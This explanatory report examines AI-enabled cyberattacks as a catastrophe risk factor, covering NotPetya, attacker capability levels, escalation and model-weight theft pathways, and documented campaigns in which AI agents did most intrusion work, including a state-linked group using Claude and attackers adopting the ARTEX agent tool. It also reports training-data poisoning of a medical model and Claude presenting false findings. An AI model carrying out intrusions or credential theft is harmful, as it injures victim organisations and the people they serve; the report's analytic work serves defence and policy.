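# Research priorities for preventing harm from state and private cyberattacks that involve AI

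## What do cyberattack, near-future AI and risk factor mean?

A cyberattack is an unauthorised action through computer networks that steals, alters, disrupts or destroys data, money or the working of a machine. Governments use cyberattacks to spy on rivals and weaken them, and criminals use them to make money. Both have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes cybersecurity as a potential early warning signal for AI risks, because attackers were already getting meaningful help from AI systems that year. Research on preventing the harm draws on several fields. Software engineers try to remove flaws before attackers find them, AI evaluators test how well new models can hack, and specialists in international relations study what would keep an attack on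 a power grid from turning into a war.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 illustrates much of the vocabulary. Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a malicious program, now known as NotPetya, that spread far beyond the country.

### One attack from first access to damage

Most attacks go through stages. The attackers gain access to one computer, move on to other machines and accounts, find the data or systems they want, and then copy, lock or damage them. A failure at any stage can end the attempt.

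The foothold often depends on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has a patch. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the name means that the maker has had zero days' head start. Attackers can also get in without a software flaw, for instance by tricking an employee into revealing a password or by paying a bribe.

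*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces the NotPetya malware to a backdoor that attackers planted in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms widely used for their tax reports. On 27 June 2017, the malware spread through the backdoor and infected most companies operating in Ukraine. Some were subsidiaries of multinationals, and through them it reached offices and factories in other countries.

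NotPetya moved from network to network using an exploit called EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue for its own operations, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. The flaw it exploited was a zero-day while the NSA kept it secret, but no longer was by June, because Microsoft had released a patch. Many firms had not installed the patch. According to Crosignani and colleagues, companies often delay updates because they fear the updates will interfere with their other software. NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to get into patched computers, so an organisation that had patched 95 of its 100 machines could still lose all of them.

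NotPetya's last stage looked like ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had built no way to track the keys, so victims could not recover their files by paying. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore called the attack destructive, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*.

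NotPetya interrupted banking, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine, according to the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*. Abroad, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and handled most of its cargo by hand during that time. The drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020).

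### What NotPetya cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from the White House. Crosignani and colleagues offer a partial check on it. They found that eight listed companies hit directly reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion, the largest being $670 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. They conservatively estimate that these companies' corporate customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much, with the loss falling mainly on customers that had few alternative suppliers. Together, these losses come to about $9.1 billion, but the study left out Ukrainian firms, hospitals and government agencies.

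In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) reviews published estimates for 24 costly incidents since 1998 and also settles on the White House figure, which is about $13 billion in 2025 dollars. He excludes estimates of $3 billion and $57 billion as outliers, which leaves a range of $8 billion to $10 billion. That range is less firm than it looks, because $8 billion is a figure Johansmeyer once gave in an off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop.

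Two other claims about NotPetya need some care. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage occurred in Ukraine. This is very unlikely to be a share of the financial loss, because if the $9.1 billion above were only the other 20%, the total would exceed $45 billion. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but Johansmeyer's list has nine outbreaks from 2000 to 2008 that cost more after adjusting for inflation, including SoBig and MyDoom at roughly $73 billion each. Those older estimates are poor. For at least four of the nine, Johansmeyer relied on a single firm, Mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. So the ranking is doubtful, but a loss of around $10 billion for NotPetya seems about right.

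### Spying, theft, disruption and destruction

Cyberattacks differ in what the attacker does once inside. Spying means reading or copying secrets, usually without interrupting anything, to avoid notice. Theft takes something of value, such as money, a trade secret or the weights of an AI model, which are the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Stealing a company's designs for a government is both spying and theft. Disruption stops a service temporarily, and destruction ruins data or equipment permanently.

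One organisation can do nearly all of this. The Department of Justice attributes NotPetya to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accuses the same unit of a long list of other operations:

- malware attacks on Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, some of which caused blackouts
- breaking into the accounts of Emmanuel Macron's party before the 2017 French election and leaking what it found
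- an attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, with malware that disrupted thousands of computers
- deceptive emails to the investigators of the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England

Criminals who disrupt services usually do it for money. Ransomware attacks halted operations for several days at the meat processor JBS and at Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States.

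These categories can be hard for a victim to tell apart. An intruder who can read an electricity company's files may also be able to switch things off, and the company's security staff will see the same intrusion either way, so they have to guess its purpose.

### Who attacks, and for whom

An interstate attack is one that a state, or someone acting for it, carries out against the government, companies or people of another state. A private attack is one carried out by criminals, activists, companies or individuals who are not acting for a state. Either kind can affect private firms. NotPetya was an interstate attack, although most of its known foreign victims were private firms.

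Some groups fall in between, with a looser tie to a government. If a state hires hackers, or picks targets for a group it does not employ, the attacks count as interstate because the group acts on the state's behalf. A state may also leave a criminal gang alone as long as its victims are foreigners. If the gang chooses its own targets and keeps the proceeds, its attacks are private, though the government that shelters it still has some part in them. Outsiders seldom see the contract or the order, so they have to infer the relationship. This is one half of attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack and for whom.

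States sometimes disguise their attacks as crime. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, NotPetya "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise" when its main purpose was to disrupt. The British government publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the White House followed within hours. Britain's cyber security centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, which Russia denied. In October 2020, more than three years after the attack, a US grand jury indicted six named officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but no court had tested the evidence at that point.

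### Five levels of attacker

Knowing whether an attacker is a state or a criminal group tells you little about its skill, because some criminal groups are more skilled than some governments. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) instead sorts operations by the resources behind them, into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of AI research.

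| Level | People and time | Budget | Already in place | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; low-priority work by capable groups |
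| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations of leading states | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to communications networks | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
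| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The scale rates operations, so one intelligence service can appear at several levels. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

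The OC scale is rough, as RAND acknowledges. OC3 groups a gang of ten professionals with a single resentful employee because RAND judges that defending against either takes a similar investment. The dollar figures can also mislead, since a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than the market price of an exploit suggests. Public evidence about the top of the scale is thin. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted reported that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks known to them never became public, so counting only the public cases underrates OC5. The experts also agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5.

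NotPetya is hard to classify. A state was behind it, which suggests OC4, but the attackers did not have to develop EternalBlue themselves. The NSA had developed it, and after it leaked, a much weaker attacker could have used it too.

### Near-future AI and AI agents

Near-future AI is AI that exists now or that someone is building with a clear path to use. The definition comes from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who calls it "near-term AI" in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). It requires only straightforward applications of existing techniques, not major research breakthroughs. Baum acknowledges that "clear", "major" and "straightforward" are vague, and that the boundary between near-term and medium-term AI shifts over time. Much of what looked medium-term in 2020 is now in use.

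The definition of near-future AI depends on feasibility and sets no upper limit on ability. Baum defines long-term AI by its ability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and notes that the categories can therefore blur. A very capable system could arrive soon and would still count as near-future AI.

The kind of near-future AI that matters most for cyberattacks is the AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Older malware such as NotPetya also ran without human direction once released, but it could only repeat what its programmers had written into it. The Foreign Office blamed NotPetya's "indiscriminate design" for its spread to European and even Russian businesses. An agent can choose its next step based on what it finds on a network, which until recently took a trained person. The number of such people is limited,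 whereas running another copy of an agent costs only as much as the computing it uses.

Murray and colleagues expect AI to fill gaps in attackers' knowledge and skill, let them attack more often, and perhaps bring new kinds of targets within reach. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI system and without it. Small gains can matter because attacks come in stages. If an attack has five independent stages and the attacker succeeds at each one 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the success rate at each stage rises to 90%, the whole attack works about 59% of the time. In the nine attack scenarios that the researchers modelled, neither weaker nor stronger attackers consistently gained more. Murray and colleagues call their estimates from these scenarios tentative and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

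### Risk factor

A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being the catastrophe itself. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). The standard example is a war between great powers, which humanity could survive but which might push the countries fighting it to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop something worse.

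Ord was writing about existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, but the same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. The counterpart of a risk factor is what EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor, which makes the catastrophe less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use both Baum's definition and Ord's in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They hypothesize that near-term AI can already act as a risk factor, even without human-level AI, partly by changing the balance of power between states and partly by affecting information security.

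## Why might cyberattacks make larger AI-related harm more likely?

The argument for treating cyberattacks as a risk factor is that an attack, or the fear of one, could lead to something worse, such as a war or a powerful AI model ending up with people who could never have built it. This argument holds even if no future attack is far worse than NotPetya. AI may make attacks cheaper and more frequent, and it is also part of much of the harm that could follow.

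One could easily argue that almost anything, including bad schools and trade disputes, makes a catastrophe more likely. So it matters how much cyberattacks add to the risk, and how they do so.

### How much a risk factor adds

In *The Precipice*, Ord measures a risk factor by subtraction. He takes the chance of an existential catastrophe with the factor at its present level, and subtracts the chance with the factor at its lowest level:

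contribution = P(catastrophe, factor at present level) − P(catastrophe, factor at lowest level)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 20% with cyberattacks at their present level and 19% with none. Suppose also that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% if such a war happens and 4% if it does not.

- At the present level: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 4% = 5.20%
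- At the lowest level: 0.19 × 10% + 0.81 × 4% = 5.14%

If cyberattacks raise the chance of war by one percentage point, and war raises the chance of catastrophe by six points, then cyberattacks raise the chance of catastrophe through war by 0.06 points. The result is small because it is only 1% of the six-point increase.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord guesses that total existential risk over the next century is about one in six. He thinks that removing any chance of great-power war would reduce that risk by roughly a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. For climate change as a risk factor, he guesses between 0.1% and 1%.

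These contributions overlap, so they need not add up to the total. A catastrophe that begins with a cyberattack and proceeds through a war counts towards both factors. Ord is also doubtful about "double catastrophes", in which two unlikely disasters coincide. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. A risk factor adds more if it slightly worsens one of the biggest risks most of the time. Cyberattacks that cause constant friction between nuclear powers could therefore matter more than one that causes a major blackout during a pandemic.

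The subtraction gives only an upper limit on what research could achieve, because no government will give up spying and so cyberattacks will never fall to zero. The probabilities are also uncertain. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written for an exercise in finding faults with influential texts, objects that Ord's estimates rest on intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion, with hardly any data to check them against. Its four writers could not agree whether such numbers are better than none. For cyberattacks, where even the direction of some effects is unclear, the subtraction is mainly useful because it requires anyone who calls them a risk factor to say which probability they raise and why it would not have risen anyway.

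### From a cyber arms race to nuclear risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe one way this could happen. AI changes how hard it is to attack and defend computer networks. They say it is disputed whether this favors attackers or defenders, but they find the arguments that it favors attackers persuasive. States then compete for better tools, which raises tension between them. If tension between nuclear states turns military, a first strike becomes more likely. Tension also gives governments and companies a reason to cut corners on safety as they build more capable AI. If they are still cutting corners when someone builds AI with general, human-level intelligence, the results could be catastrophic.

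The argument about cyberattacks is barely developed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give cybersecurity four short paragraphs in an eleven-page paper, mostly about what AI can do for attackers and defenders. They cover the step from a cyber arms race to catastrophe in a single sentence, with no historical case and no estimate of its likelihood. They present the whole paper as a hypothesis, which is reasonable, but it should not count as evidence that a cyber arms race makes catastrophe more likely.

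Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of causes and risks is more informative than the passage. It connects cybersecurity to sources of existential risk only through relations between states, which are linked to nuclear weapons, biological weapons, uncontrolled AI and the diversion of resources from other dangers. They say that they do not consider cybersecurity a primary risk factor for any of these, and that it could be treated as a component of relations between states.

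A ransomware gang that stole an advanced AI model could do great harm without souring relations between governments. The diagram includes such gangs as a source of existential risk only when they do sour those relations, which seems too narrow. At least five pathways seem worth separating, and they fail at different steps.

### Direct damage to essential services

In the most familiar scenario, attackers use AI agents to break into many power companies, hospitals and banks. The services fail at the same time, each failure makes the others harder to repair, people die for lack of heat or medicine, and society never recovers.

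Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario called "Cascading Collapse". State-backed hackers release an adaptive virus against an enemy's financial system in retaliation for an earlier cyberattack. The virus spreads through a worldwide network of AI services into commerce, healthcare and defence. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and panic and political instability follow.

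Martin ranks cyberattacks alongside biological weapons as the most worrying near-term weapons that AI could enhance. But in Martin's cyberattack scenario, the damaged systems are eventually restored, though recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild or replace them. Martin puts the scenario in a group rated highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, and sees no obvious path from that group to existential catastrophe, apart from the spread of dangerous weapons. Martin acknowledges that the ratings come from intuition, though this one seems right.

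The direct damage from cyberattacks is a good reason to protect hospitals and power grids, but it is a poor explanation of how cyberattacks could end civilisation, because a long outage is not in itself a permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable disruption, even when catastrophic, from irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction. A month without electricity across a continent might kill a great many people and would still count as recoverable. To cause a permanent loss, an attacker would have to destroy equipment faster than the rest of the world could replace it, or keep destroying it for years.

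### Theft or sabotage of AI systems

A state or criminal group could also break into an AI developer, copy a model's weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. The attackers could then use it for something they couldn't do before, such as designing a weapon or launching many more cyberattacks. The developer would still have its own copy, so there may be no outage to alert anyone. Unlike damage to a power grid, the theft can't be undone, because nobody can recall the stolen copy.

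The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting of about fifty experts in Washington in July 2025. Participants considered the theft of model weights a strategic and geopolitical danger, and worried particularly about groups that lack the means to train an advanced model but could turn a stolen one into a weapon. They thought many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up.

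It is less certain what a thief would do with a stolen model. The thief would need a lot of computing power to run a large model, and would have to want to cause serious harm. The theft also matters less if a nearly equivalent open-weight model is already available. Most criminals want money, and one participant at the meeting observed that they make plenty without AI. The main concern is therefore theft by a state, or by a group with unusual aims and enough resources to use the model.

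An attacker could also sabotage an AI system by tampering with it during development. If the developer fails to notice, many people may come to rely on the compromised system. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an experiment on an AI system for recommending drug doses, in which adding 8% of faulty training data changed the dose by more than 75% for half the patients. Testing should catch a change that large. A change that stayed hidden until the attacker wanted it would be more dangerous, but the experiment doesn't show how hard that would be to achieve.

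### Escalation between states

States often break into each other's networks, mostly to spy. A state that finds an intruder in the network that controls its power stations or missiles might mistake spying for preparation for an attack, or blame the wrong country, and retaliate. The target might retaliate in turn, and the conflict could escalate from cyberattacks to armed force and eventually to the use of nuclear weapons.

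The first misreading has an older parallel in the Cuban Missile Crisis. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* describes how an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace in October 1962 because its pilot made a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back before they met. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, asked Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation. The mission was routine, but that was hard to believe during the crisis.

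AI agents could make such mistakes more likely. The experts at the 2025 meeting expected even short periods of independent action by AI to speed up cyber operations and make it harder to control them, manage escalation and attribute attacks. Some of them recalled the Morris Worm of 1988, a simple program that escaped its maker's control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that a state might also be more tempted to strike first deliberately if it gains better access to its rival's secrets or better protection for its own.

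The step from cyberattack to armed force is the hardest to believe. Britain and the United States responded to NotPetya with public blame and an American indictment, and the 1962 flight did not start a war either. Even if war did break out, it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. *Great power conflict* estimates about a one-in-three chance of some war between great powers before 2050, but only a 0.05% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. These are one writer's best guesses, and the upper end of the catastrophe range is forty times the lower. Still, if Ord is even roughly right about great-power war, a small increase in its likelihood from cyberattacks could matter more than a much larger effect on something less dangerous.

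### Hurried AI development under threat

Cyberattacks between states could make a government reckless with AI even without a war. Repeated attacks might convince it that a rival is ahead in AI or about to take the lead. It might then press developers to move faster and its armed forces to adopt AI sooner. If developers shorten their tests as a result, a system could go into use with a flaw that lets it do serious harm before anyone can stop it.

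Rivalry has led governments to develop dangerous technology before. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases from its research facilities killed dozens of people. 80,000 Hours points out that all this happened without a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

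None of that shows that cyberattacks in particular make governments hurry, and Ord's subtraction raises a problem for the argument. Without cyberattacks, AI companies would still race each other for customers and governments would still want AI for their armies, so the pace of AI development might change very little. Attacks could even slow it, if a government responded to a theft by imposing strict security rules on its developers.

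The strongest argument that cyberattacks make larger AI-related harm more likely is again about theft. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. If a rival can copy its model next week, the developer no longer has that lead or the extra time for safety work. Careful development would then depend on AI developers' security, which also matters because a thief might misuse the weights.

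### Loss of trust and attention

The last pathway is slower: repeated cyberattacks could gradually weaken a society's ability to respond to other dangers. They take up officials' time, cost hospitals, companies and governments money, and make people less sure that a message from their bank or health ministry is genuine. If a pandemic or a serious failure of an AI system follows, the response may be late because the people who should be organising it are busy or because nobody believes them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk, and this would be the accumulative type.

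Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect an arms race to distract governments, much as some writers feared COVID-19 would distract them from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Ord thinks calling climate change a "distraction" gives the wrong emphasis because the word sounds too mild. He prefers to think of it as a stress on national and international relations that uses up the capacity to solve other problems.

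Trust is probably more exposed than software. Participants at the 2025 meeting expected AI to help defenders find and fix software flaws, but also to make impersonation, deceptive messages and disinformation more effective. If they were right, attackers will shift from exploiting such flaws toward deceiving people.

Tension between states can harm cooperation on other dangers. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan. The same year, Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. But the tension in these cases came from a territorial dispute and an invasion. Nobody has shown that cyberattacks harm cooperation in a comparable way, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

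Ord's point about double catastrophes also applies, since a wave of cyberattacks and a pandemic are both uncommon and so unlikely to coincide by chance. He allows that arguments that rely on two disasters coinciding can work if one makes the other more likely. A pandemic could plausibly make cyberattacks more likely because attackers choose when to attack. A state that wanted to weaken a rival, or a gang that wanted a hospital to pay quickly, might wait for a pandemic.

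### The case that cyber catastrophe is overstated

People have made alarming predictions about computer networks for more than thirty years. Tom Johansmeyer reviews them in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. In 1993 two RAND analysts announced that cyberwar was coming. Nearly twenty years later the political scientist Thomas Rid replied that it had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. Another political scientist, Erik Gartzke, argued that a state would start a cyber war against the United States only if it had decided that it could also face American conventional forces. Russia's cyberattacks during its war in Ukraine have been less decisive than some people expected.

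Johansmeyer thinks fear of AI is following the same course. He notes that warnings about AI and cybersecurity often depend on words like "could" and "may", and he thinks AI-driven defences could neutralise much of the threat. He also quotes James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who considers the idea of cyber catastrophe "entirely imaginary".

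In CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, Lewis counts an event as a catastrophe only if it causes casualties and destruction on a mass scale, as Covid-19 and California's wildfires did. By that standard, he writes, "There has never been a catastrophic cyberattack." NotPetya does not qualify, although it was expensive.

Lewis gives two explanations for why cyberattacks have not done more harm. The first is that societies recover. Lewis (2017) compares the fear of cyberattack with predictions in the 1930s that a few bombs would cause panic, topple governments and wreck economies. Maersk recovered by reinstalling computers over ten days, which fits this view. The second is that attackers have goals that limit the damage they want to do. Lewis says in *Rethinking Cybersecurity* that cyberattack is not random and reflects national policies for coercion and crime. A state that blacks out a rival's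 cities invites retaliation and may lose access it was using to spy. A ransomware gang needs its victims to stay in business long enough to pay.

People who warn of cyber catastrophe should account for the thirty years that have passed without one. That record is good evidence against a high annual risk, but it is consistent with a lower one. If the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack had been 10% every year, thirty years would have passed without one only about 4% of the time. If the chance had been 1% a year, that would have happened 74% of the time. A steady 1% a year would still make at least one catastrophe more likely than not over a century.

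The chance may also change over time. Ord argues that a good record with biological weapons partly reflects how few people were able to use them, and is a poor guide once a hundred times as many can. Similarly, the restraint of intelligence agencies is weak evidence that amateurs with AI agents will show restraint. It may also be weak evidence of how the agencies would act in wartime, as Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020) argues in reply to Lewis. According to this article in the industrial trade press, Russia and China have already placed malware and hardware implants in the American power grid. If so, it is only mildly reassuring that they have not used them in peacetime.

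Much of the support for the sceptics' view of AI dates from 2025. The experts who met that July agreed with Johansmeyer that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental. At that point, AI agents succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about an hour. In its January 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists noted that this ability had continued to improve rapidly.

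Even so, the sceptics largely rebut the claim that direct damage from cyberattacks could cause permanent catastrophe, because that claim overlooks resilience and repair. They also weaken the case for escalation, because states have exchanged a great many cyberattacks without going to war over them. Accidental escalation remains a concern, since Gartzke's argument is about a government that chooses war and is less reassuring about one that misreads an intrusion during a crisis.

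Lewis's definition of a cyber catastrophe does not cover theft. A thief could copy the weights of every advanced AI model in the world without meeting it, since nobody would die and nothing would break. Repairing systems afterwards would not undo the theft, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to hold back, because stealing secrets is their job.

The sceptics' own arguments come close to supporting the concerns about hurry and lost attention. Johansmeyer mainly objects that exaggerated fear takes resources from problems such as food security and climate change, and could lead to unnecessary escalation. But fear also drives governments to rush their AI programmes, and it can do so after an attack that caused little damage or a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Better defences would only partly help with that. Governments would also need reliable measurements of what attackers can do with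 AI, including when they can't yet do much.

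## How have states and private groups used AI in attacks so far?

In September 2025, a spying group used an AI model to do most of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations, and broke into a few of them. In October 2026, another group aimed AI agents at more than 200 organisations, and in November Google reported an attack that it believes ran from start to finish without a person. Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from companies that sell AI models or security services, and outsiders can rarely check it. Governments confirm that such attacks have become more common but publish few details. AI models have also broken into real companies' systems during tests, but this is weak evidence of how attackers use AI, because nobody set out to attack the companies.

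### The campaign that used Claude

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected the spying campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it breached a few of them.

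Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It examined the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by likely value. People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. They also stepped in at about four to six decision points in each intrusion, for instance to approve the move from studying a network to breaking in. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

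Anthropic could watch this campaign closely because the attackers were using its own model. But it named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other companies could have used to check its account. It also had to correct the speed it first reported, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear what it is a share of. If it is a share of actions, a person who made the five decisions that mattered would appear to have done very little.

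The campaign was unusual for its time. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) found that in the last quarter of 2025, attackers were mainly using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster.

### A zero-day and a six-hour theft

In May 2026 Google announced that it had found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had probably helped to develop. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google believed that its discovery may have prevented the attack. In the full report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described attackers as moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI, whereas three months earlier it had written mostly about productivity.

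The criminal case that Google's analysts cite most dates from about the same time, although they did not publish it until September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a single attacker, whose motive investigators suspect was money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and pre-written instructions to set up a group of AI agents there. The agents collected thousands of login details in under six hours, fixing their own errors and changing their network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own systems.

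Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, investigated the intrusion directly, so the account of what the agents did is probably reliable. The number of stolen credentials is a poor measure of the harm, because passwords are mostly useful for further attacks and many stolen ones never lead to any.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that one could by then assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro. That is a sensible assumption for someone defending a network, but "in some capacity" would include even a criminal who asks a chatbot to translate an email. The findings behind the remark are a little more specific. According to Cybersecurity Dive, both criminal and state-linked groups had used AI to find new targets and exploit vulnerabilities, among other things.

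### ARTEX, a testing tool that attackers adopted

Most of the known attacks in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a tool for penetration testing. In a penetration test, a company pays or permits someone to break into its network to find weak points. ARTEX directs several AI agents, which use commercial AI models to look for vulnerabilities and exploit them. Its makers released it in July 2026 as open-source software, which anyone can download and change.

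Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) says malicious use had begun by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the website where programmers share code, on 8 October, but copies already existed elsewhere. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it shows that ARTEX kept spreading after it was taken off GitHub.

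In one early case, the American security company CrowdStrike found computers that an attacker had used against financial firms in South Korea and concluded that the attacker had stolen data. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) does not say who ran the campaign, so it could be either an interstate or a private attack. Later in October, Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940 for other attacks with ARTEX. One of them reached customers of the software company ConnectWise through their supplier, much as NotPetya reached its victims through an accounting program.

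### Vapor Panda

A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to the Chinese state ran the largest documented campaign with ARTEX. From 17 October 2026 it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group ran ARTEX with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The targets included foreign ministries, a European country's presidency, telecoms companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology. CrowdStrike had watched the campaign for 11 days when it published, and the campaign was still going on.

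CrowdStrike is surer of the number of targets than of the number of victims. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the victims at about 140, based on CrowdStrike's statement, made with moderate confidence, that about 70% of the targets were confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful break-in. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at nine organisations. Both figures can be right, because getting into one computer is only the first stage of an attack. The nine organisations are less than 5% of the targets, but they are the better measure of how much spying CrowdStrike could prove.

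CrowdStrike found that the group had gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, had probably got into a third, and had broken into an interior ministry in the Middle East.

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents, which shared what they had learned and tried another route when something blocked them. In one intrusion, planning alone took about 1.4 billion tokens of input. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read, so this is roughly a billion words, though much of it was probably the same material read repeatedly.

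We have unusually good evidence of what the agents did because the attackers carelessly let their control system expose its files to the internet intermittently, and CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts. The evidence of who was behind the agents is harder to judge. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that, as of early November, neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage of it cited confirmation from any government or victim.

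### The European Commission

One victim of an AI-assisted attack that month did come forward, but only after the press had reported it. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool.

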